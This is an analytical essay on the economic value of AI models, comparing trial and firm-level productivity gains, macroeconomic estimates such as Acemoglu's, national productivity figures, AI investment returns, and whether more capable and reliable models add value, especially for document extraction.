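According to Demirer and colleagues' reading of the literature, the trials found gains of 15% to 50% on most tasks. Most firms, however, report little or no gain. There are several competing explanations, and they do not all explain the same part of the difference.

Researchers tend to pick tasks that suit a model, and so do users. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, respondents estimated that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A programmer may use AI to build a dashboard that nobody would have paid for before. This choice of tasks helps explain why trials show larger gains than surveys. It can't explain why coding rose by 30% in the firms Chen and Stratton studied while finished work hardly changed, because both figures describe the ordinary work of the same companies.

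Light use explains much of what the surveys found. A tool that saves some of the staff an hour a week will not transform a firm, however well it works. If light use were the main reason, gains should grow with use. At the company that ordered its programmers to double their output, heavy users did gain far more than average users, although *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cautions that productive people may simply use the tools more.

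Measures of time may miss improvements in quality, such as the dates that Extract included but council staff had left out. Some of METR's programmers said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. But across software as a whole, bugs and incidents have increased and the use of new apps has not, which is evidence against an improvement in quality. Unmeasured quality is therefore a good reason to doubt small differences between studies, but it probably doesn't explain why pass-through is low.

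The best direct evidence is for rework and review. Two large studies with different data both find a smaller gain in finished software than in written code, and in one of them, logged reviews got longer at the same time.

Executives prefer to blame slow reorganisation for the gap between faster tasks and company results. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that at almost every company, staff report gains but the company as a whole sees no results. Other executives told Peck that they would have to redesign entire workflows. Peck adds that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, and that some banks are holding back because they fear liability if an AI agent makes a purchase that a customer did not want.

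This explanation has some support beyond anecdote. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) finds that British firms with better management practices are more likely to adopt AI, and that the link is stronger than for other technologies. But this finding doesn't show which firms profit from AI. The explanation is also hard to refute, since any missing gain can be attributed to a reorganisation that has not happened yet. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would check whether firms that redesigned their review process get more finished work out of the same tools than firms that did not.

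The outlook is somewhat better for extraction than for code. The figure of 1.3 to 2.7 times as fast already includes the time people spent checking, the bottleneck that absorbs much of the gain in software, whereas a rise in lines of code does not. The effect on a firm's output then depends on how much of its work is extraction and what comes after it. If extraction takes 5% of a firm's hours and a model with review halves that, the firm saves 2.5% of its time. If half of that saving became extra output, the increase would be 1.25%. A county's election results are more or less finished once they are in the table and somebody has checked them, so most of the saving becomes more results, but an insurance claim still has to wait for the assessor, so less of the saving becomes finished claims.

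## What the savings add up to in the economy

An insurer that saves 2.5% of its staff's time has gained something, but few firms handle as much paper as an insurer. To get from savings on particular tasks to a figure for a whole country, economists usually start from a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Hulten's theorem concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the labour and capital used. In its simplest form:

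gain in TFP ≈ share of all costs that go on the task × proportional saving on the task.

Suppose a country's firms spend £1 in every £100 on a task, and a new tool makes the task 30% cheaper. They can now produce the same things for £99.70, so productivity rises by about 0.3%. Even a tool that did the task for free would raise productivity by only about 1%, which is why an economist can be impressed by a tool and still expect it to have little effect on the economy.

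The theorem is an approximation for small changes. It assumes that prices reflect costs. It also assumes that the people and equipment a tool frees are put to equally productive use elsewhere, which leaves out the problem of pass-through.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known use of the theorem for AI is by the MIT economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. The calculation has four inputs:

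1. AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, using AI would pay for itself on 23% of that work. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 4.6% of all work.
3. On this work, AI saves 27% of the labour cost.
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of such work, so the saving on total cost is 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 15.4%.

The result is 0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.7%, so ten years of AI would make the economy about 0.7% more productive, or 0.07% a year. A later version of the paper gives 0.66% for the decade. Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high, because the early trials tested tasks that are fairly easy for AI. GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, since firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for GDP growth as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

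The 27% is roughly midway between the time savings in Noy and Zhang's writing trial and those in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Both studies used models that are now several generations old. The 23% is even less reliable because it comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for its own system, whereas thousands of firms can share one language model.

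### Cheaper models, new tasks and faster research

If models keep getting cheaper, using them should save money on more than 23% of the work they could affect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a task that costs 5 cents today would cost about a fifth of a cent in three years. If using models saved money on all the work they could affect (the 19.9%), Acemoglu's formula would give 3.1% instead of 0.7%.

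For extraction, this objection is weaker than it looks. The model is already a small part of the cost of each record, and the larger parts, review and reorganisation, don't get cheaper when computing does. Computing has also become more expensive in some respects. Carollo and colleagues note that the data-centre boom has pushed up the price of memory chips.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a much higher figure from the same method. It replaces Acemoglu's 27% productivity effect with 175.1%, projected from its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It also does not consider whether using AI is profitable. Multiplying 19.9% by 175.1% and 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years.

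That multiplication doesn't work because Acemoglu's 27% is a cost saving, and no cost can fall by 175%. If the 175% means that people get 2.75 times as much done per hour, the time per task falls by 64%, and the formula gives 7.2%.

| Version of the calculation | Share of exposed work where AI pays | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu, if AI always pays | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
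| *Scaling Laws*, as published | 100% | 175% | 20% |
| *Scaling Laws*, as a cost saving | 100% | 64% | 7.2% |

Even 7.2% would require every exposed task in the economy to speed up as much as the paper projects for professional work. The table also shows that two people can apply the same theorem and get estimates that differ tenfold, because they disagree about adoption and how much time a model saves.

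Another objection is that the formula counts only work that somebody already pays for. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, starts from the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. The 0.7% covers mainly the first two. Acemoglu answers that nobody yet knows what the new tasks will be, which is fair but a poor reason to expect none. Extraction already provides small examples. Before anyone converted the old election results in the OpenElections archive, typing them in had a cost share of nearly zero, so Hulten's theorem gives the work almost no weight, however useful the records turn out to be.

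The most consequential objection is that faster research could raise the growth of output year after year, whereas making a task cheaper raises its level only once. In an interview for MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, the economist Jonathan Haskel, formerly of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, calls AI an "innovation in the method of innovation". The usual reply is that research has slow steps too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones, who argues that steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit the effect on new ideas. In the long COVID review by Cox and colleagues, for example, extraction was little more than a quarter of the work. Larger effects on research would require more capable models that can do much more than extraction.

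### An illustration for document work alone

Unlike these estimates, the calculation below separates document work from other uses of AI. It is an illustration rather than a forecast. The pay figures are official and rounded, and most of the other inputs are assumptions.

In May 2023, the US government's occupational wage survey counted about 152 million employees, who earned an average of about $65,500 a year, or about $10 trillion altogether. Four clerical occupations consist largely of reading and entering information.

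| Occupation | Employees | Average pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.5 million | $50,000 | $75 billion |
| Billing and posting clerks | 430,000 | $47,000 | $20 billion |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 240,000 | $49,000 | $12 billion |
| Data entry keyers | 150,000 | $39,000 | $6 billion |

Workers in the four occupations together earned about $113 billion, or 1.1% of all pay. Office and administrative support, a category that also includes secretaries, receptionists and postal workers, earned roughly 9%. The low case applies the smallest speedup from the tests that timed the whole job, 1.3 times as fast, to the four occupations. The high case applies the largest speedup, 2.7 times as fast, to the whole category.

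| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical share of all pay | 1.1% | 9% |
| Share of the clerks' time spent on extraction | 50% | 33% |
| Share of that work that firms give to a model | 50% | 100% |
| Time saved, including review | 23% | 63% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| **Gain in TFP** | **0.04%** | **1.1%** |

Both cases also assume that firms turn all of the saved time into output or lower costs, that the model's price is negligible, and that costly errors are no more common in the reviewed records than in records made by hand. If firms used only half of the saved time this way, both results would halve.

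With US GDP at roughly $33 trillion, the low case is worth about $12 billion a year and the high case about $350 billion. The high case exceeds Acemoglu's estimate for all uses of AI, so it is best read as an upper limit. It assumes that every firm hands over all of its clerical extraction to AI, including blurred scans and documents with their own awkward rules. If AI paid for itself on only 23% of the work, as in Acemoglu's calculation, the high case would fall to about 0.25% of GDP.

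The table also leaves out the time that people outside office support spend on extraction, a large omission that lowers the estimated savings. Planning officers, medical researchers, nurses, lawyers and surveyors all fill in records, but wage surveys count jobs rather than tasks. For every 1% of their working time that people outside office support spend on extraction, a saving of 63% would add another 0.3% to productivity. Nobody seems to know the true percentage, and this work could add more to productivity than everything in the table.

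So extraction alone could plausibly be worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is plenty to support the weak conclusion that models create real value. It supports the strong conclusion much less, because even the high estimate, spread over ten years, would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the national figures.

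### What the national figures show

British firms report a small gain so far. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) considers AI as one of three explanations for faster productivity growth since early 2024. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, quotes the report's central finding that firms in the Bank's regular survey think AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years. The Bank converts this to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. It attributes most of the faster growth to firms no longer holding on to spare staff, as they had in 2022 and 2023, and to higher employment costs, which reduced the number of low-paid jobs.

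The firms expect AI to add about 0.9 points a year over the next three years, at least four times the gain they report so far. In the Bank's February survey they expected 0.6 points, which Haskel already called "really a lot".

A gain of half a percent is most of what Acemoglu expected from a whole decade. The comparison is rough, because the Bank measures output per worker rather than TFP, and the firms estimated the gain themselves. But if they are even roughly right, Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low.

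In the United States, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the bureau's annualised rate for the third quarter alone as 3.6%, but one quarter's figure is a bad guide to a trend.

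A 2.1% rise in productivity is close to the average since 1947, which MIT puts at about 2%. It also equals the average that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated for the period since the end of 2019, which began almost three years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect appears small so far.

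Some economists doubt that underlying productivity has improved much. Output per hour can rise simply because firms run their staff and machines harder. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect and showed growth of only 0.2% over a year. Frey compares this with a headline rate of 1.8%, but that was an annualised rate for a single quarter, so the gap between the two is not exact. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also finds that the apparent boom disappears after such adjustments.

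Erik Brynjolfsson, by contrast, thinks productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 as firms entered a "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). This is the later part of a J-curve, in which productivity first dips while firms learn and reorganise, then rises above its old path. Productivity growth of 2.1% over the latest year doesn't rule this out, but it isn't the acceleration one would expect in a harvest phase.

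Furman takes a position between the two. Interviewed for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. He thinks some firms are still losing time to experiments, most have barely started, and perhaps a tenth have worked out how to benefit a good deal. If he is right, the small average could include large gains at a few firms. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same outlet that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

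### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, whether or not anybody later puts it to good use. Using models produces a gain only when it makes work more productive, for example when an insurer settles more claims with the same staff. Some of the confusion about AI and growth comes from treating spending on data centres as a benefit of models.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman estimates that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending above the earlier trend was 1.3% of GDP, and about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. A $1 million imported server adds $1 million to investment and subtracts $1 million as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP. Extra spending by people whose shares went up brings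 the estimated total effect to about 0.6%.

These estimates come from a single model of the economy, which the Federal Reserve also uses, and they deliberately exclude any productivity gain from AI. Furman thinks such a gain has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". If the data-centre boom ended and the gains on AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

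Britain shows a similar pattern. Heaton reports a Bank of England estimate that new AI activity accounts for just under a fifth of British growth since the start of 2026, but this mostly reflects firms that develop and install AI rather than firms that use it. Productivity in the information and communication sector has picked up but has not exceeded its pre-pandemic average.

Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026) reports that in the computer revolution, too, firms making hardware and software contributed strongly to productivity growth at first, while most of the growth later came from industries that used the technology heavily. That history is a reason for patience, but an unsuccessful technology would also show plenty of building and little gain from use at this stage.

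### Useful, worth the cost, worth the investment

It is easiest to establish whether models are useful, and the planning and medical tests have more or less shown that they are for extraction. It is harder to establish whether the benefits outweigh all the drawbacks, including review, set-up, missed errors and harm to people who never agreed to bear it. Whether models justify current investment is a separate question, because investors need future profits large enough to pay for the data centres, and satisfied customers do not guarantee those profits.

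The technology critic Molly White argues in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024) that models can be useful without being worth the harm they cause. White found them handy for small jobs such as proofreading and simple code, roughly as a careless intern might be, but did not think this modest help justified the industry's energy use, spam and other damage. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so White's estimate of the benefit is out of date. The reasoning still holds, since the harm can grow along with the benefit.

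In *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often* (2025), the data scientist Max Woolf describes using models at the media company BuzzFeed for jobs such as sorting articles into categories, which is close to extraction. Woolf found the models good at this work but thought the companies selling them were too weak financially to reward their investors. Woolf rightly saw no contradiction between these opinions, since a tool can do a job well and still cost its maker more than customers will pay.

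Optimists and pessimists about AI investment can both cite revenue and share prices. According to Carollo and colleagues, the firms that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. Furman calculates that seven companies tied to the AI build-out more than tripled in value after ChatGPT's launch, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

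On 23 July 2026 the seven biggest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, Feng reports. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a large rise in revenue that day, but its free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, had turned negative. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that investors may be paying for gains that arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). All this is little evidence about whether a model can do a task such as reading an invoice, because share prices reflect guesses about the sellers' future profits and can halve while customers save as much as before.

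Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) puts the cost of the AI build-out at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. A 10% annual return on that sum would require industry profits of about $1 trillion a year, before the cost of replacing worn-out chips. The underlying paper, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), warns that companies increasingly fund construction with forms of debt that hide the risk, so a shortfall would hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

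### Who keeps the gain

The invented record in the discussion of errors cost $2 to make by hand, or 5 cents for the model plus 60 cents for review. Leaving errors aside, the customer saves $1.35 on each record, and the seller receives 5 cents, from which it must pay for computing. A seller without rivals could charge almost $1.40 before the customer went back to the clerk. If several sellers offered similar quality, they would undercut one another until the price approached the cost of running the model.

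Freely available models add to this pressure, because a firm can run one without paying its developer. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of American businesses in one dataset paid for platforms associated with such models, but that their share had grown quickly among heavy users who shop around for low prices.

At the ratio in this example, the high case for document work would save customers $350 billion a year and bring sellers about $13 billion in revenue. That revenue is less than 2% of what the United States now spends each year on the build-out. This doesn't show that the investment is a mistake, because hard documents cost more per page and the data centres serve many other uses and countries. But extraction could be very valuable to its users and still do almost nothing to justify the spending, so anyone who defends the investment has to rely on other, more expensive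 uses of AI.

The customers may not keep the saving either, since competition should push insurers to pass much of it on to policyholders as lower premiums. The saving still counts towards productivity if statisticians measure prices well.

Much the same happened in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which the current build-out has already overtaken as a share of the economy. Several companies that laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and their customers kept using it at low prices. Model sellers that lost money could instead raise their prices, but customers who use models for extraction could bear a large increase. If the model's price in the example rose tenfold, to 50 cents, the customer would still save 90 cents on every record.

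## Whether more capable models are worth more

The model in the invented example gets one record in twenty wrong and still saves the customer money. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones people had in mind when they first argued that usefulness does not depend on intelligence, so the argument can be tested. If it is right, better models should add little to the value of routine work.

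### Four positions

Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares language models to the autoregressive models economists use to forecast the next value in a series from past ones. An autoregressive model exploits correlations without explaining them, but a good prediction is enough for many purposes, among which Askitas includes drafting and summarising. The comparison also implies that a language model will do well while new cases resemble old ones and badly when something changes, which is close to Chollet's view. Askitas adds that a model cannot anticipate a truly novel idea, because an idea that nobody has expressed cannot appear in the training text. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that claim outdated, but the point about drafting and summarising doesn't depend on it.

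Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute comes closest to the opposite view in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). A person who is good at one task is usually good at similar ones, but a model may solve one problem and fail at a nearly identical one. Mitchell takes such failures as a sign that models do not understand the world as people do. Most jobs also require people to see how tasks relate to one another and to adapt when circumstances change. There is a shortage of radiologists today, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Mitchell accepts that models can assist or replace people in some domains, so she disagrees with Askitas about how far those domains extend.

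Rabanser and colleagues, who include the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, treat reliability as separate from capability, since a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one highly reliable at the work it suits. They want engineers to measure reliability and design for it, as aircraft makers do, instead of waiting for better models to provide it.

A fourth position is that models already have general intelligence, so the question is out of date. OpenAI has come close to claiming this. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's description of ChatGPT as having the intelligence of "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Whether that amounts to general intelligence depends on the definition. Even if it does, the question remains, because a model with general intelligence could still earn money from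 tasks that don't require it, just as a mathematician could be paid to type in dates.

### What a better model adds to a simple record

Some evidence supports Askitas on record-keeping. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes EconEvals, a set of tests built around the US government's list of work activities. The researchers generated 50 realistic requests for each of 40 activities and gave them to ten models. A language model then judged whether each answer was better or worse than one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

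The ten models differed most on instructing or advising people, and least on verifying things and keeping records. All three activities that involve maintaining records (medical records, operational records and equipment inventories) were in the fifth of activities with the smallest spread between models. Documenting operational procedures was an exception, with the third-largest spread, perhaps because writing a procedure is closer to giving advice than to keeping records.

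The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result doesn't show how today's models compare. The grading is a bigger problem. A small spread means that the judge rated the answers similarly, and a judge that compares overall quality could easily miss a wrong digit. The requests also contained all the information a model needed, unlike a blurred scan. By contrast, on the hard documents in ExtractBench Pro, the error-free rate ranged from 0% to 61% across systems.

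The cost formulas for the invented record show how much a better model could be worth. The table lists the cheapest option at progressively lower model error rates, assuming a reviewer catches 90% of errors.

| Share of the model's records with an error | Cost per record if an error costs $10 | Cost per record if an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| No model, clerk only | $2.10 | $7.00 |
| 5% | $0.55, unreviewed | $3.20, reviewed |
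| 1% | $0.15, unreviewed | $1.16, reviewed |
| 0.1% | $0.06, unreviewed | $0.55, unreviewed |

When an error costs $10, the weakest model saves $1.55 and the best one adds only 49 cents, so Askitas is roughly right in this case. When an error costs $500, the best model adds $2.65, because it makes fewer expensive errors and eventually lets the firm stop reviewing.

A firm can stop reviewing only if it knows that its error rate is that low. To be 95% confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 is wrong, it would have to check about 3,000 records and find no errors. It would also have to repeat the check when the documents or the model changed.

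### Whole projects instead of single records

Capability matters much more when a model does a whole job. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model and between 17.9% and 21.3% for three others.

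A sixteenfold rise in a year can come from a much smaller improvement in capability, because a project counts only if the whole result is good enough. If a project has 20 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 83% of the time finishes about 2.4% of projects, while one that gets each step right 95.7% of the time finishes about 41%. Another test of office work in Anthropic's table awards partial marks, and the gap between models there is much narrower. Fable 5.2 scored 66.1%, and the other four models scored between 52.0% and 61.8%.

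For a client, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, and trying the model first costs $70, mostly for the time someone spends judging the result. If the model succeeds 2.5% of the time, the client saves an average of $12.50 in fees and loses money overall. At 41.3%, the average saving in fees is about $206, which leaves $136 after the cost of trying. The model is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 14% of the time, so improvements are worth nothing to this client until the success rate passes that threshold, after which each one is worth a good deal.

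This counts against the view that intelligence hardly matters for economic value, but it doesn't contradict the narrower claim about extraction, because copying a date into a field doesn't take 20 steps.

### When the user is the limit

Model capability had a much smaller effect in a trial where a person stayed in charge of the work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks averaging about 26 minutes. Some worked alone, and others worked with one of 13 models, assigned at random. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

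Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. At that rate, halving the time would take more than eight years. The paper attributes 56% of the improvement to computing power used in training and the rest to better methods, but that split deserves little weight because the estimated effect of computing power is so imprecise. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 6% less time (*p* ≈ 0.31), but the true effect could be anything from about 16% less time to 6% more.

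On analytical and writing tasks, people working alone received an average quality grade of 3.5. The models' unedited answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best model averaged more than 6. People who used a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had, because they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

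So users limited the gain, even though a good grade would have doubled their pay. Presumably many of them could not tell how good the model's draft was. People who can't spot a model's mistakes may also fail to notice when its answer is right. A firm that buys a better model and changes nothing else could therefore get faster work of the same quality.

The trial also found much smaller gains on tasks that required several steps and outside tools, such as extracting information from several PDFs of more than 100 pages each and running statistical tests on it. Access to a model raised earnings by 34 cents a minute on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on the analytical ones, and the 34-cent gain could be due to chance. However, participants had text-only chatbots with limited access to tools, while current agents can open the files themselves.

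The 8% a year may therefore be too low for the way people work now. METR's pilot found a much larger gain from a newer model, but only on a single research task, so the true figure for ordinary offices is unknown.

### Being right every time

A firm that wants to stop checking a model's answers needs a model that is right nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question six times.

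On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The stricter score requires a model to answer each of the four variants correctly four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the drop mostly reflects repeated errors on the same questions rather than random inconsistency. If its errors were independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would give a strict score of about 70%, not the 92.4% it achieved. The published figures imply that it had blind spots on about 11 of the 544 questions, which it got wrong every time, and answered only a few others inconsistently. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from varying answers. A firm can detect varying answers by asking a model again,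 but this doesn't expose blind spots.

The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores don't show how reliable models are in everyday work. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual volunteers, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right. If their errors were independent, they would get all four variants in a group right about 68% of the time with one try at each. Nobody ran that test on people, but the best models may well do better on it than individual volunteers would.

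People and models fail at different things. Reading text in images was among the easiest skills for people and one of the hardest for models, which is a problem for anyone who works with scanned documents. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. More reasoning could help a model apply the amendment note in a fund report, but it probably won't help much with reading a smudged digit.

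Reliability may not be really separate from capability, since the more capable models in these results were usually more reliable too. The 18 models rank almost the same by single-try accuracy as by the strict score. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, shows a similar pattern over 226 questions that each model answered three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions and gave mixed results on 13, while the small model GPT-6 Luna was right all three times on 42 and gave mixed results on 100.

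Rabanser and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion. Over 24 months of new models, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measure. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency is

*C* = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

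An agent that always succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1 for consistency, while an agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every task scores 0.04. Both have the same accuracy, but a firm can learn which tasks to give the first agent, whereas the second might fail at any of them.

The formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. Applied to the counts in *EarthRecord*, it gives Qwen 3.7 Flash 0.79 and Claude Haiku 5.5 0.67, although Haiku was right all three times on 93 questions and Qwen on 44. Qwen scores higher because it was wrong all three times on 129 questions. A weak model can therefore be consistent without being useful, so a buyer needs to look at consistency and accuracy together, as Rabanser and colleagues intend.

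They also answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is reliable by definition, but no model is close to that on realistic tasks, and two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. This is correct, though the newer tests suggest that models gain a good deal of reliability before they become perfect.

Another finding is more reassuring for extraction. The models handled technical faults and changes in data formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the same instruction. A firm that extracts records can largely avoid that weakness because it uses the same schema and prompt every time, although the wording of its customers' letters will still vary.

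### Reliability from better tools

Perrett and colleagues object to claims that models can replace experts. In a 2016 competition, statisticians wrote programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and had it write 20 separate programs.

Three of the programs did not run. Five produced absurd results, two of them with typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations (statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large). Eight had errors about as small as those of mid-ranking human entries, although they understated their uncertainty more than most. The remaining four did worse than these eight. No program matched the best human entries.

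Someone who saw only one program would have judged the model nearly an expert or dismissed it, depending on whether that program was one of the eight good ones or one of the failures. The researchers reasonably conclude that a test should repeat the same task and measure the size of the errors, because an average can hide large errors and differences between attempts.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because its programs were first attempts without feedback, while the human entries came from people who had chosen to compete. It also covers only one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Models' results in mathematics later that year count against the paper's claim that language models "cannot reason".

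All eight good programs called an existing package that carries out a difficult statistical method. Eleven others tried to program a different method from scratch, and none did as well. The same model with the same instructions was therefore fairly dependable when it used a tested package but erratic when it wrote the method itself. This supports the view that engineering can make a model somewhat more reliable without making it more intelligent. A firm could require the package, and a simple range check would catch an error of 100 billion standard deviations, but it would miss a result that was wrong by a plausible amount.

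LlamaIndex's purpose-built extractor beat OpenAI's general coding agent in the July extraction test, at less than a third of the cost per page. But by November the coding agents were slightly ahead on harder documents, so more capable general agents can catch up with purpose-built tools.

### Proofs without much productivity

Models have now solved major open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts the months of expert guidance behind the proof with the hundreds of results OpenAI released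 in October, most of which came from a single prompt (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Measured productivity gains remain modest. Firms in the Bank of England's survey credit AI with raising productivity by about half a percent over three years, and American productivity is growing at close to its long-run average. If a lack of intelligence had been limiting the economic value of language models, one would expect larger gains from systems that can solve problems mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

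Intelligence may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be valuable. In the eBay case, a system nobody considered intelligent raised trade by a tenth. The mathematical results suggest that great ability at a hard intellectual task need not have much economic effect.

Part of the explanation is how people check the work. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it, so nobody had to read all 17 million lines. An unreliable model is good enough with a checker like that, because a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. In the cost formula, the catch rate is practically 100% and the error cost is close to zero. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved only a tenth of the conjectures it had chosen, but its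 failures did no harm to anyone who checked the answers.

A homeowner's letter about a burst pipe is far easier to understand than the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can certify that the damage happened on 3 March rather than 9 March. Someone has to read the letter, or the insurer has to accept some risk of error. A program can check a formal proof, however, so a model can be more dependable in practice at research mathematics than at clerical work, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a person.

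Even in mathematics, people had to vet the formal statement of the hypothesis, because Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement but not whether the statement expresses what was intended. Experts in number theory had already done this, and their work resembles that of the person who writes a schema.

The other part of the explanation is demand. Thousands of firms have invoices to enter, but a proof can be a historic achievement without saving any firm an hour of work. A model can therefore become more capable without doing more that people will pay for.

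### The reply that effects lag

National figures can't yet show what the newest models are worth. The latest American productivity figures run to the end of September 2026, but OpenAI's mathematical results came in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the Riemann proof came in November. Most studies of firms cover even older models.

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a school of thought that expects such a delay because it sees AI as a "normal technology", comparable to writing or the printing press, which transforms society gradually as people and institutions adapt. This would explain why productivity figures are weak even though models are strong. Kapoor and Narayanan argue along similar lines.

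EconEvals offers some support. Wan and colleagues had a language model simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot and estimate the time saved at each step. By this estimate, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of American occupations. Anthropic's data showed little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. If the predictions are right, most of the possible gain is still to come.

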